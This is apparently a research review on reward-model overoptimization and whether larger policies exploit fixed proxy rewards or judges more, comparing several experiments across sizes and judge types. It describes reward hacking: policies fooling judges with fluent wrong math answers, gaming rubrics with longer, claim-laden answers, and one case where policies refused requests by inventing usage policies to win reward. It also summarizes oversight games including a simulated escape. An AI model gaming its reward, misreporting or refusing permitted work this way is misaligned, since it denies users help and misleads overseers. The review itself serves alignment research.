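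The paper reports the equal peaks and equal gaps as approximations, and its own curves imply that they can't both be exact. Suppose proxy reward rises in proportion to d, as it roughly did. In best-of-n, the gap then equals some multiple of d plus βd², so two policies with identical gaps at every distance must have the same β. If they also peak at the same distance, they have the same α, and the larger policy could not have gained less than the smaller one. The same argument applies to reinforcement learning, with d log d in place of d².

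The discrepancy could still be small, as these invented figures for best-of-n show.

| | Smaller policy | Larger policy |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in gold reward | d(1 − 0.25d) | d(0.7 − 0.175d) |
| Gain in proxy reward | 1.2d | 1.05d |
| Gold gain at the peak (4 nats) | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| Proxy gain at the peak | 2.40 | 2.10 |
| Growth of the gap by the peak | 1.40 | 1.40 |
| Growth of the gap by 9 nats | 2.85 | 2.63 |
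| Unmatched share at the peak | 58% | 67% |

Both policies peak at 4 nats, and even at 9 nats the gaps between their proxy and real gains differ by only 8%, which most people would call almost the same on a plot. But the larger policy improves less, so the gap is a larger share of its proxy gain. The findings of Gao and colleagues imply this pattern whatever the exact figures. Judged by that share, their larger policy exploited the proxy more, because it improved less while its gap stayed about the same.

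### Equally fast by which measure

The two policies peak at the same KL distance. Gao and colleagues add in a footnote that the larger policy had moved a shorter KL distance after the same number of reinforcement-learning steps, so it must have taken more steps to reach its peak. Without a KL penalty, KL distance grows roughly as the square of the number of steps. If the larger policy's KL distance at some step were 64% of the smaller one's, it would need about 25% more steps to reach the common peak (1/√0.64 = 1.25). Each step also takes more compute, since it updates five times as many parameters.

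This slowness may come from the training settings. Gao and colleagues list a "learning rate multiplier" of 0.004 for reinforcement learning but don't state what it multiplies. It may apply to the learning rates OpenAI used to train GPT-3. The GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), gives these as 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ for the 1.3-billion-parameter model and 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ for the 6.7-billion-parameter model. If so, the larger policy trained at only 60% of the smaller one's learning rate and would have moved more slowly regardless of how readily it exploits a reward model. This is a guess, but it is a reason not to treat the footnote as evidence that large policies are slow to exploit reward models.

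Proxy reward is a third way to measure progress. Gao and colleagues consider it as an alternative to KL distance because training directly raises it, and they found that best-of-n and reinforcement learning look much more alike when plotted against it. By this measure, the larger policy does worse. It gained less gold reward by its peak, while the gap between proxy and gold reward grew by about the same amount, so its proxy reward must also have risen less. In the table, proxy reward rises by 2.1 for the larger policy and 2.4 for the smaller one. A developer who stopped training after a fixed gain in proxy reward would therefore overshoot the peak sooner with the larger policy, but one who stopped after a fixed number of steps would overshoot it later.

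### Testing the explanation from the prior

Gao and colleagues adopt an explanation from Korbak and colleagues, in which policy size matters only through the prior because a larger policy starts with a better model of how people write answers.

Best-of-n never changes the policy's parameters, so the policy's starting distribution and the two reward models determine the whole curve. Equal peaks show that the two starting policies were alike in whatever determines the peak, but the idea of a prior doesn't explain why they were alike.

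The two initial policies must have differed in more than average quality. If the larger policy's answers had just scored higher by a constant amount, both policies would have gained the same amount of gold reward.

The larger policy's answers may also have varied less in quality. In the model of selection on noise, with best-of-16 sampling and an error variance of 1, reducing the variance of quality from 1 to 0.6 lowers the gain in gold reward from 1.25 to 0.84. The gap between proxy and gold reward grows by 1.40 instead of 1.25. Gold reward therefore improves by a third less while the gap is only 12% wider, which is close to what Gao and colleagues describe, though selection on noise alone can't produce a peak in gold reward.

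A proof by Aouad and colleagues supports the same reading. For any quantity f, the average under the optimized policy is at most the KL distance plus the logarithm of the average of eᶠ under the starting policy. If the starting policy's gold rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and f is t times the gain in gold reward for some positive t, then the average gain is at most KL/t + tσ²/2. The value of t that minimizes this bound gives σ√(2·KL), or √2·σ·d. If the larger policy's answers vary less in quality, its σ is smaller, which lowers the limit on its gain at any given distance. Aouad and colleagues used a single reference policy of 4 billion parameters, so they did not test how σ changes with size. Gao and colleagues don't report the spread of gold reward among each starting policy's answers, which would have shown directly whether the larger policy's answers vary less.

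The explanation has a further weakness for reinforcement learning. These policies were trained without a KL penalty, so the explanation assumes that early stopping has the same effect as a penalty. The two were equivalent for gold reward, but the penalty also raised the proxy reward at a given KL distance, which widened the gap between proxy and gold reward. Penalized and early-stopped policies with the same gold reward must therefore have been different policies. The explanation has to account for the gap being nearly equal across policy sizes, but the equivalence it relies on doesn't hold for the gap.

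A reader raised this difference under a post about the paper on the forum LessWrong. Gao and colleagues replied that they had no great answer, but guessed that penalized runs take many more steps to reach the same KL distance and that something odd happens in the extra steps. They also said they were less confident in the equivalence than in their other results, because it was sensitive to the training settings. If their guess is right, it also affects the policy comparison, since the larger policy took more steps to reach a given distance too. The extra steps may have widened its gap, and if both policies had taken the same number of steps to reach the same distance, the larger one might have exploited the proxy slightly less than the smaller one.

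### Whether the effect had already saturated

Both policies were far larger than the 12-million-parameter proxy reward model, the smaller by a factor of 100 and the larger by a factor of 500. If exploitation depends on how far the policy surpasses the reward model, but levels off once the policy is well ahead, the comparison would show no effect of policy size even if size matters when the two are closer. A reward model that small may also make mistakes so crude that even a weak policy can find them, in which case a more capable policy would have no advantage.

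The repeat with a 3-billion-parameter proxy addresses this directly. The smaller policy had 0.4 times as many parameters as this proxy, and the larger one had twice as many. If exploitation jumped once a policy became larger than its reward model, the results for these two policies should have differed, but Gao and colleagues report only that they were similar. This is fair evidence against a sharp jump at the point where the policy and proxy are the same size, at least for models of this kind.

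The comparison using the 3-billion-parameter proxy is weaker evidence against a gradual effect. The gold model is only twice the proxy's size and comes from the same family, so the two probably share many mistakes, and exploitation of those mistakes doesn't show up in the gold reward. In the version of their paper published in 2023, Gao and colleagues added a warning that the synthetic method gives only a lower bound on overoptimization, and that the underestimate probably gets worse as the proxy approaches the gold model in size. Gold reward also peaks later with a larger proxy, so a run of a given length shows less of the decline. Exploitation was easier to see with the small proxy, but that proxy may have been too easy to exploit, a problem the larger one corrected.

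The larger policy was also the same size as the gold model, so gold reward may have been a less reliable measure of its answers than of the smaller policy's, particularly after heavy optimization. The data can't show which way this would bias the comparison.

### Whose answers trained the proxy

Gao and colleagues built the comparisons by having the gold model label pairs of answers "from the policy", but they didn't specify which policy. They used the 1.2-billion-parameter policy in most of their experiments, so the answers probably came from it. If so, the larger policy's answers would have been less like the proxy's training data from the start, which should have made the proxy's scores less accurate and easier to exploit. Finding no extra exploitation despite this would be slightly more reassuring than it looks.

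Alternatively, each policy may have had its own proxy, trained on that policy's answers. Gao and colleagues write that they held the reward model's *size* constant, which is compatible with either reading. Developers often train a separate reward model for each policy, but an experiment done that way would not test whether a larger policy exploits the same fixed reward model more. Using separate proxies would also affect the gap, because Gao and colleagues rescaled each proxy's scores to match the gold model's confidence before subtracting one from the other.

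### Two sizes, briefly explored

Comparing two policies that differ fivefold in size can rule out a large effect of size but not a gradual one. Gao and colleagues describe a single run for each policy against each proxy. If the KL distance at the peak fell by 8% with every fivefold increase in parameters, nobody could distinguish that change from ordinary variation between runs, yet over a thousandfold increase it would add up to about 30%. The comparison also can't show whether the effect changes past some threshold above 6 billion parameters, as Gao and colleagues warned it might once policies could manipulate a reward model.

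They introduce the experiment as a brief exploration, list a more detailed study of policy size as future work, and call the evidence "very preliminary" in the LessWrong post. They also report visually similar results in a second setting, where a model answers questions using a web browser, but don't say whether they varied policy size there. Later authors have mostly kept the caveat. For example, *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) describes the finding as a weak dependence on policy size across the two sizes tested. Raychev and colleagues have since tested four policy sizes and found that the largest peaked earliest against one kind of judge.

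In the 2022 version of the paper, Gao and colleagues write in a footnote that a result "contradicts some other internal findings" and may be an artifact of the setup. The footnote is attached to a sentence about how much data reward models need. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance, and the larger ones did not need substantially less data to pass this threshold. The footnote is easy to mistake for a caveat about the policy-size results because it appears at the bottom of the page where they begin. In the 2023 version, the footnote is attached to the same sentence but no longer mentions internal findings.

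## Later policy-size experiments with learned reward models

To repeat the 2022 experiment, researchers would have to optimize policies of several sizes against one fixed reward model, then compare where gold reward peaks and how wide the gap between proxy and gold reward becomes. Raychev and colleagues came closest, training four policies against the same reward models. They found that the effect of size depended on the kind of reward model. With one kind, the largest policy's gold rating peaked long before the others', while with the other kind, larger policies scored higher. Two studies from 2024 also varied policy size, but one didn't measure exploitation at each size and the other had no fixed reward model.

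### Four policies against the same judge

Raychev and colleagues chose creative writing, where no program can check whether an answer is good. Their reward models are judges that read a prompt and two stories and pick the better one. All the models belong to Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3 family. They trained the gold evaluator, which has 32 billion parameters, on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories to pick the one with more votes. They then trained the smaller proxy judges on its choices for about 22,000 pairs of human-written stories. In the policy-size comparison, they kept the judge at 4 billion parameters and used policies with 0.6, 1.7, 4 and 8 billion.

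This removes one doubt about the 2022 experiment, because the judges were trained only on stories written by people, so no policy was helped or hurt by having written the proxy's training data.

There were two kinds of judge, which differed in both output format and training. Direct judges gave only a verdict and were trained to imitate the gold evaluator's verdicts. Reasoning judges wrote out an analysis first and were trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct verdicts. On human-written stories, the reasoning judges agreed with the gold evaluator more often than the direct judges did at every size.

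The policies learned by online *direct preference optimization* (DPO). For each prompt the policy writes two stories, and the judge compares them in both orders. If the two verdicts cancel out, the trainer discards the pair. Otherwise the preferred story y⁺ and the rejected story y⁻ enter the loss

−log σ(β log[π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x)] − β log[π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x)]),

where π₀ is a frozen reference policy, normally the starting one. This is the usual reward-model loss with β log(π/π₀) in place of the reward. Reducing it makes the preferred story more likely relative to the rejected one, and a larger β keeps the policy closer to π₀. "Online" means that the pairs always come from the current policy. As with PPO, training can therefore carry the policy towards stories that the judge misjudges.

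The judge compares stories rather than scoring them, so Raychev and colleagues calculated an Elo rating for each policy every ten steps. A policy rated R₁ beats one rated R₂ with probability 1/(1 + 10^((R₂ − R₁)/400)). A 100-point lead means winning 64% of comparisons, and a 400-point lead means winning 91%. Ratings depend on the evaluator and on which policies are in the pool, so only differences within one pool are meaningful.

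The 4-billion-parameter policy trained with a reasoning judge showed overoptimization between steps 320 and 460, when its proxy rating rose by 163 points while its gold rating fell by 301. These changes imply that the training judge would pick the later policy's story over the earlier one's 72% of the time, and the gold evaluator would do so only 15% of the time.

### Direct and reasoning judges give different answers

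With direct judges, larger policies reached higher gold ratings at every size. Averaged over the five best snapshots of each run, the 8-billion-parameter policy scored 1,645 and the 4-billion-parameter policy 1,467. Their gold ratings peaked at steps 450 and 420 of about 460. Neither had clearly passed its peak when the records ended, so these runs can't show whether policy size moves the peak. In separate runs with a direct judge, lowering β from 0.1 to 0.002 raised the best gold rating from under 400 to over 1,100. This also suggests that training had stopped well before the point where more of it would lower the gold rating.

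With reasoning judges the largest policy again reached the highest peak, but it did so around step 130 and then declined.

| Policy parameters | Step at which gold peaked, reasoning judge | Peak gold Elo with direct judge minus peak with reasoning judge (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | near the end | −35 (−134 to 49) |
| 1.7 billion | near the end | 113 (43 to 176) |
| 4 billion | about 320 | 135 (49 to 241) |
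| 8 billion | about 130 | 302 (158 to 573) |

The last column shows that larger policies lost more by training with the reasoning judge. Increasing the policy from 4 to 8 billion parameters raised the peak gold rating by about 250 points with the direct judge but only about 80 with the reasoning judge.

The intervals reflect uncertainty about the recorded comparisons but not variation between training runs, and Raychev and colleagues did only one run per setting. Ratings also fluctuate within a run. In two runs with 4-billion-parameter reasoning judges, one trained for the task and one off the shelf, the gold rating changed by 76 and 128 points between steps 450 and 460. The exact peak steps are therefore uncertain, though steps 130 and 320 are nineteen snapshots apart.

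A larger judge had the opposite effect, delaying the peak. A 4-billion-parameter policy peaked at about step 320 with a reasoning judge of its own size, at step 460 with an 8-billion-parameter one, and at step 440 with a 14-billion-parameter one. Gao and colleagues likewise found that gold reward peaks later with a larger proxy. The timing may depend on how far the policy surpasses its judge, although a larger judge may simply make fewer mistakes that any policy could exploit. The better way to divide 12 billion parameters between policy and judge depended on the kind of judge. With direct judges, an 8-billion-parameter policy and a 4-billion-parameter judge scored 1,645, against 1,513 for the reverse, but with reasoning judges they scored 1,402, against 1,488.

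Raychev and colleagues also fitted a regression to the best-five averages from all 16 combinations of policy size, judge size and kind of judge.

| | Gold Elo per doubling of policy size | Gold Elo per doubling of judge size |
|---|---|---|
| Direct judges | 176 | 136 |
| Reasoning judges | 119 | 116 |

The gain of 119 points per doubling of policy size is compatible with the early peak at 8 billion parameters, because it is based on the average of a run's five best snapshots, which excludes whatever happens after the peak. That average also measures the level a policy reached, including any advantage from its greater initial skill. The regression has six coefficients for 16 data points, and Raychev and colleagues offer it as a description of these runs rather than a law.

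They suggest that larger policies may exploit a judge's weaknesses sooner, but say their data do not identify a mechanism. Alternatively, larger policies may run out of real improvements sooner. In the curves Gao and colleagues fitted, such a policy would have a smaller α and so peak earlier even with the same β. Elo ratings do not measure the proxy–gold gap, which could show which explanation is right. All the models came from one family and were trained with one algorithm on one kind of task.

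### Errors that the gold evaluator shares

The gold evaluator is itself a direct Qwen3 judge, and all the proxies were trained on its verdicts. The direct proxies may therefore share more of its mistakes than the reasoning proxies do, which would hide some exploitation. One sign of this is that 94% of the stories from the 4-billion-parameter policy trained with a direct judge of the same size had the same opening line when the policy's gold score peaked.

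Raychev and colleagues also used a different Qwen3 judge, with 235 billion parameters, to compare the best 4-billion-parameter policies from the two kinds of training. Based on the gold ratings, the policy trained with the direct judge should have won about 69% of comparisons when the training judge had 4 billion parameters and 82% when it had 14 billion. It won 43% (17 of 40) and 63% (25 of 40). Most of the direct judges' advantage disappeared with the change of evaluator, but the 235-billion-parameter judge followed a different rubric and gave one verdict per pair, and Raychev and colleagues call the check inconclusive.

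Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found the opposite ranking of the two formats in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. Their gold evaluator was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model that reasons before it scores, and they trained Qwen3 judges of up to 14 billion parameters on its scores. Policies trained with direct judges showed the usual overoptimization. Policies trained with reasoning judges earned high gold scores, but did so by refusing the user's request, inventing a usage policy that forbade it, and adding an assessment that the refusal was appropriate. An 8-billion-parameter policy learned this strategy by training with a 4-billion-parameter judge, and the strategy also worked on the 120-billion-parameter gold evaluator, so a policy can exploit an evaluator larger than itself.

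In both experiments, policies scored higher with the gold evaluator when their judge had the same format as that evaluator. Liu and colleagues had also trained their reasoning judges to reproduce the gold evaluator's written reasoning, and found this step essential. Errors shared by the judge and the gold evaluator would explain both results, though neither experiment isolates them. If that explanation is right, the steady gains of larger policies under direct judges may include exploitation that the gold evaluator missed, and the runs with reasoning judges are more informative about policy size. Liu and colleagues' three policies, of 4, 7 and 8 billion parameters, can't be used to isolate the effect of size because they came from different model families or generations.

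### Smaller gains for larger policies

*Does RLHF Scale?* (Hou, Du and colleagues, 2024), an older study of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), avoids a learned gold evaluator by using problems with known answers. The researchers trained policies of 9, 32 and 200 billion parameters with fixed reward models of 32 and 200 billion. They measured accuracy on MATH (competition mathematics), LiveCodeBench (programming) and GPQA (graduate-level science). With the 32-billion-parameter reward model, training raised average accuracy by 4.4 percentage points for the smallest policy and by 1.9 for the largest. Larger policies also gained less with the 200-billion-parameter reward model.

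Hou and colleagues conclude that larger policies benefit less from training with a fixed reward model, and suggest that inaccurate reward models may be one reason this kind of training scales poorly. But a policy can also gain less because it has less room to improve, or because the same training changes it less.

The largest policy may have gained less because it had less room to improve. Before this training, the 9-billion-parameter policy averaged about 32% on the three benchmarks, so its gain of 4.4 points removed about 6.5% of its errors. The largest policy gained 1.9 points and would have had to start at about 71% to remove the same share. If it started lower, it corrected a smaller share of its errors, and lack of room would not fully explain its smaller gain.

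Hou and colleagues saw the training reward climb steadily while accuracy on MATH and LiveCodeBench levelled off. This doesn't establish exploitation, because the reward model also scored ordinary conversation, and some of the extra reward may have reflected better answers that these benchmarks don't test. The curves also average over runs with different reward models and sampling settings, and they don't separate policies by size.

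The result agrees with Gao and colleagues' finding that the larger policy gained less gold reward. It extends that finding to much larger policies and to answers whose correctness does not depend on how persuasively the policy writes. It leaves open their other finding, that the gap between proxy and gold reward hardly changed with policy size.

Gains also don't always shrink as the policy gets larger. In the summarization experiments of *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, ordinary reinforcement learning raised the win rate against human-written summaries from 16% to 21% for a 1-billion-parameter policy and from 25% to 64% for a 2.8-billion-parameter one. However, the larger policy also had a larger proxy and a different gold model, so policy size may explain none of the difference in gains.

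### When the policy is its own reward model

The clearest report of smaller policies overoptimizing more comes from Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. Direct alignment does without a separate reward model. It takes the Bayesian formula for the best policy under a KL penalty and solves it for the reward:

r(y) = β log[π*(y)/π₀(y)] + β log Z.

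The last term is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels when two answers are compared. Developers can therefore fit the policy directly to a fixed set of human comparisons, and the policy's probabilities define an implicit reward. The original DPO does this with the loss given above.

Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two related losses, each with seven values of β. Their gold measure was the share of comparisons in which GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the one in the dataset. This share generally rose and then fell as KL distance increased, and the curve Gao and colleagues had fitted for reinforcement learning described it well.

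The smallest model did worst. At the same β, it moved much further from its starting point, and its quality began to fall almost at once. The 6.9-billion-parameter model was less prone to overoptimization and showed little or none with the IPO loss. Rafailov and colleagues also found that a summary's length predicted its implicit reward best in the weakest models. They hypothesize that a model with little capacity relies more on simple features such as length.

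But in this experiment the policy and the reward model are the same network, so they grow together. The larger Pythia models may therefore do better because their reward models are larger, as in the 2022 experiment.

Overoptimization can also arise differently here, because training uses only the answers in the dataset and the policy can't learn to repeat a new answer that scored well. The policy can still drift towards an untested answer because the data contain no evidence against it. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a prompt with three possible answers. In the data, the first answer beats the second once and the second beats the first once. If the reference policy gives those two answers equal probability, the loss is lowest whenever the trained policy does too. The loss is the same whether they each get half the probability or almost none, with nearly all of it going to the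 third answer, which appears nowhere in the data.

Raychev and colleagues use the same loss but take preferences from a separate, unchanging judge of newly written stories. Unlike the Pythia experiment, their experiment therefore tests exploitation of a fixed reward model.

### Training steps and KL distance

Raychev and colleagues locate peaks by training step, while Gao and colleagues compared them by KL distance, so the early peak with reasoning judges may only appear to contradict the 2022 result. Raychev and colleagues did save KL figures, but these had been smoothed or otherwise processed in a way that nobody can now fully reconstruct, and some are negative, which a true KL distance can't be. They draw no quantitative conclusions from these figures.

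The two policies' peaks can be roughly compared in KL distance by assuming that it grows quadratically with training steps, as it does without a penalty. DPO's β restrains that growth, so the figures are only illustrative. If KL distance grew equally fast in the 8- and 4-billion-parameter policies, the larger one peaked at (130/320)², or about 17%, of the KL distance at which the smaller one peaked. If the square root of the larger policy's KL distance grew about 2.5 times as fast as the smaller one's, both peaked at the same KL distance, as in 2022. If it grew faster still, the larger policy peaked at a higher KL distance, though after fewer steps.

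Two experiments give some reason to doubt that the larger Qwen3 policy moved so much faster. Gao and colleagues' larger policy covered less KL distance in the same number of steps, and Rafailov and colleagues' smallest model drifted furthest at the same β. If the Qwen3 policies behaved likewise, the 8-billion-parameter one overoptimized at a far shorter distance, which conflicts with the 2022 result of Gao and colleagues. But Raychev and colleagues used the same learning rate for every policy, whereas Gao and colleagues may have used a lower rate for their larger policy than for their smaller one. The 8-billion-parameter policy could therefore have moved unusually fast. The discarded pairs add to the uncertainty, since a policy whose stories the judge ranked more consistently would have had more pairs to learn from at each step.

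The two experiments do disagree when training is measured in steps, since the larger policy took more steps than the smaller one to reach its peak in 2022 and fewer in 2026. A developer who found that the 4-billion-parameter policy could train safely up to step 320, and then trained the 8-billion-parameter policy for as long, would have gone 190 steps past the larger policy's peak. That would be a serious mistake even if both policies peaked at the same KL distance.

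## Experiments with prompted language-model judges

Instead of training a reward model, developers can prompt an existing language model to grade answers. Because the judge is also a language model, researchers can compare its capability with the policy's. They have proposed two accounts of what determines exploitation. In the *gap account*, it depends on how capable the policy is relative to the judge. In the *judge account*, it depends on how accurately the judge grades, regardless of which model wrote the answers. If the policy grows while the judge stays fixed, exploitation should start earlier and be more severe under the gap account, but change little under the judge account. The experiments so far fit the judge account better, but most of them used judges at least as capable as the policy.

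### Both accounts in one formula

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, give the gap account a mathematical form. They treat oversight as a game between an overseer and an attacker, and give each model a separate Elo rating for each role. The overseer's chance of winning depends on its rating, E_O, minus the attacker's, E_A, by the same formula that Raychev and colleagues used for policies. A model's rating in a game depends on its general ability, g. Very weak models all play equally badly, very strong ones all play equally well, and in between the rating rises in a straight line. In that middle range

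E_O = a_O + m_O·g_O and E_A = a_A + m_A·g_A.

If the slopes m_O and m_A are equal, the outcome depends only on the difference in general ability between attacker and overseer, which is the strict form of the gap account. If m_A is zero, the outcome depends only on the overseer's ability, which is the judge account. For example, if both slopes are 1 and the intercepts are equal, the overseer wins 24% of games against an attacker 200 points more capable and 9% against one 400 points more capable. If m_A were zero, it would win equally often against both.

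Engels and colleagues estimated the slopes in four games, using ratings from the public leaderboard Chatbot Arena to measure general ability. In Mafia, a party game in which one player hides a secret role, both sides' game ratings rose with general ability, but the overseers' rose faster. In a debate game and a simulated escape from an AI company, more capable overseers did better, while more capable attackers did hardly any better than weaker ones. Attackers gained more from ability than overseers only in a game where they hid a flaw in a program and the overseer tried to find it. Even there, stronger attackers won more often only because more of their hidden flaws worked, and their working flaws were no more likely to go undetected.

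None of the four games fits the strict gap account, but they are weak evidence about reward exploitation because the attackers were prompted and had no training against the overseer. A policy in reinforcement learning gets thousands of graded attempts against the same judge. Engels and colleagues leave training against the overseer to future work.

### Three policy sizes and one medical judge

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) compared the widest range of policy sizes under one prompted judge. They trained Qwen2.5 policies of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters to answer medical questions. Each question had a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for a good answer. GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial OpenAI model, marked each criterion as met or not, and the reward was the weighted share it marked as met. A panel of three stronger models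 (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then applied the same rubrics to the same answers, but the policies never trained on the panel's verdicts. On answers from the untrained 7-billion-parameter policy, GPT-4o-mini disagreed with the panel's majority on 17% of criteria, usually because it was too lenient.

The *exploitation rate* measures how much of the policy's newly gained credit is undeserved. Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues list the criteria that the judge, GPT-4o-mini, credits now but did not credit at the previous checkpoint. The exploitation rate is the share of these criteria, by weight, that all three panel members reject. If the judge newly credits ten equally weighted criteria and the whole panel rejects four, the rate is 40%. The measure is conservative because it does not count a credit as exploitation if even one panel member accepts it.

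The rate began near 39% for all three policies and rose by about 25 percentage points in each, so policy size made no visible difference by this measure. At the end of training, the judge's scores were also similar across policies, but the panel's scores were higher for larger policies, which made the gap between the two scores narrower. The gap didn't necessarily grow less for larger policies, since they probably also started with higher panel scores.

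The panel's score peaked at step 250 for the smallest policy, step 200 for the middle one and step 400, the last checkpoint, for the largest. Raychev and colleagues found the reverse with reasoning judges, where the largest policy peaked first. However, the peaks were shallow enough that small fluctuations could have moved them a long way. At every size, the checkpoint with the highest training reward had a panel score less than 2% below the peak.

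As the judge account predicts, replacing the judge had a much larger effect than enlarging the policy. When Mahmoud and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter policy with gpt-oss-120b, which agreed with the panel on 92% of medical criteria, the exploitation rate was less than half as high from the start and stayed between 15% and 21% without climbing. Using a policy more than four times larger had left the rate unchanged.

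Policies with equal exploitation rates can still gain different amounts of unearned reward. If the judge credits a criterion, withdraws the credit and later restores it, the criterion counts as new twice. Late in training, when scores barely rise, many of the new credits may be restored ones. The rate also can't detect exploitation of the rubric itself, because the panel applies the same rubric. When the panel used the rubric, it preferred the answers of the policy trained with the stronger judge to the original policy's on 86% of medical questions. Without the rubric, the same three models preferred the original answers on 78%. The trained policy's answers were longer, covered more of the rubric's criteria and contained more false claims. Some of the larger policies' advantage with the panel could come from exploiting the rubric more thoroughly in this way.

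The experiment also doesn't show whether the judge, GPT-4o-mini, was better or worse than each of the three policies at writing medical answers, because Mahmoud and colleagues tested it only as a grader. They trained each policy only once.

### Two policies crossed with eight judges

Improving the judge both raises its accuracy and reduces the policy's advantage over it, so an experiment that changes only the judge can't separate the two accounts. Wang therefore varied both the policy and the judge, to find combinations with similar gaps between policy and judge but different judges. The policies were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, trained on grade-school mathematics problems from GSM8K. The eight judges came from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families and had 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Wang trained the smaller policy with seven of them and the larger with five, for 12 combinations.

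The judge received a problem and a solution, but not the correct answer, and was asked whether the solution's final answer was correct. The reward depended on how strongly the judge favored "Yes" over "No". The policies were trained with *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), which samples several answers to each problem (eight here) and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. There was no KL penalty, and both policies had the same learning rate, which removes one doubt about the 2022 experiment.

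In every combination where Wang recorded the judge's acceptance rate, that rate rose, but accuracy on held-out problems never rose by more than four percentage points. With the 1-billion-parameter OLMo judge, the smaller policy's accuracy fell from 33% to 2% while the judge's acceptance of its answers rose from 62% to nearly 100%. When Wang repeated the training with correctness as the reward, the larger policy improved by 5.4 points, so the judge had caused its earlier lack of progress. The smaller policy showed no clear improvement with this reward either.

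The exploits were simple. In one, the larger policy correctly worked out that three people drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures, then gave the total as 31 instead of 41, and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge accepted the answer. Of 220 such answers that Wang and an AI assistant read, 127 first went wrong in the solution's plan and 54 in the arithmetic. The policies did not pad their answers or insert strange phrases. Even a weak policy can write a fluent wrong solution, so being better at finding exploits may not have helped a larger policy much.

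To compare combinations, Wang set each judge's threshold so that it accepted 80% of the policy's correct answers at the start of training. The false-positive rate, F, is the share of wrong answers above that threshold, and F₀ is its starting value. The *fooled fraction* is

h = (F − F₀) / (1 − F₀),

or how far the judge has moved from its initial error rate towards accepting every wrong answer. For the smaller policy and the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge, F rose from 0.265 to about 0.86, so h reached about 0.81. Onset is the first step at which h stays above a threshold for two consecutive five-step windows, and the plateau is the average of h over steps 101 to 150.

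### Two pairs that contradict the gap account

Wang measured each judge's grading accuracy by its AUC (area under the curve), the probability that it scores a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. The judge's lead over the policy is logit(AUC) − logit(policy accuracy), where logit(p) = log(p/(1 − p)). Wang chose two pairs of policy-judge combinations to test the gap account before finishing the experiments on them. In each pair, the smaller policy faces the judge with the larger lead, so the gap account predicts that the smaller policy will fool its judge no sooner than the larger policy does.

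| | 0.5B policy, 3B judge | 1.5B policy, 7B judge | 0.5B policy, 1.5B judge | 1.5B policy, 3B judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's parameters ÷ policy's | 6.3 | 4.9 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Judge's lead in skill | 2.40 | 1.49 | 1.76 | 0.99 |
| Onset at h = 0.3 (step) | 17.4 | 44.8 | 14.0 | 22.5 |
| Onset at h = 0.5 (step) | 25.8 | 89.9 | 19.4 | 37.0 |
| Plateau | 0.82 | 0.41 | 0.98 | 0.65 |

The opposite happened in both pairs. In the first, the smaller policy fooled its judge 3.5 times sooner than the larger one at the higher threshold and 2.6 times sooner at the lower threshold. It also did so at a smaller KL distance, 5 to 7 nats compared with 14 to 16 for the larger policy, so the difference in timing was not simply due to the larger policy moving more slowly.

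In the notation of Engels and colleagues, these pairs are evidence against equal slopes. They suggest that the judge's ability matters more than the policy's, though the policy's may still matter. The measure of the lead is somewhat arbitrary, because it subtracts skill at solving from skill at grading, and the two may not be in comparable units. But the ratio of parameter counts puts each pair in the same order.

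Across all 12 combinations, judges with higher AUC tended to have lower plateaus (Spearman rank correlation −0.69, 95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). The correlation between the plateau and the judge's lead was −0.30, with an interval that included zero. For onset, neither correlation was clearly different from zero.

The 12 combinations can't distinguish between the two accounts, although the results appear to favor the judge account. For any one policy, the lead is the logit of the AUC minus a constant, so the two measures rank that policy's judges identically. Only comparisons between policies can therefore favor one account over the other, and there are just two policies, with seven combinations for the smaller and five for the larger. The interval for the difference between the plateau's two correlations runs from −0.95 to 0.00, and it is probably too narrow because it treats the combinations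 as independent although they share policies and judges.

A smaller test also gave some support to the judge account. Wang held out three judges and fixed predictions for them before examining the training results. The order predicted from AUC matched the order of their plateaus, which a random guess would achieve one time in six.

Judge size predicted the plateau only within a model family. The larger judge in each family was fooled less. Gao and colleagues found the same pattern for learned reward models, and Liu and colleagues found it for judges trained on preference labels without reasoning. Across families, judges of 7 to 8 billion parameters had plateaus of 0.37 (Qwen), 0.67 (Llama) and 0.85 (OLMo), so the parameter ratio between policy and judge is a poor measure of the gap. Even judges of the same size and origin can differ in usefulness. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026)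 trained three judges from one 32-billion-parameter model and found that the one trained on the policy's own answers improved that policy most.

### Policy size under the same judge

Four of the judges graded both policies, which gives a direct comparison of policy size.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted at the start (0.5B / 1.5B policy) | Onset at h = 0.3 | Onset at h = 0.5 | Plateau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
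| Qwen 1.5B | 45% / 56% | 14.0 / 17.0 | 19.4 / 21.0 | 0.98 / 0.97 |
| Qwen 3B | 27% / 36% | 17.4 / 22.5 | 25.8 / 37.0 | 0.82 / 0.65 |
| Llama 3B | 45% / 54% | 18.7 / 34.4 | 39.0 / 45.5 | 0.83 / 0.80 |
| Qwen 7B | 16% / 22% | 49.4 / 44.8 | 192 / 89.9 | 0.37 / 0.41 |

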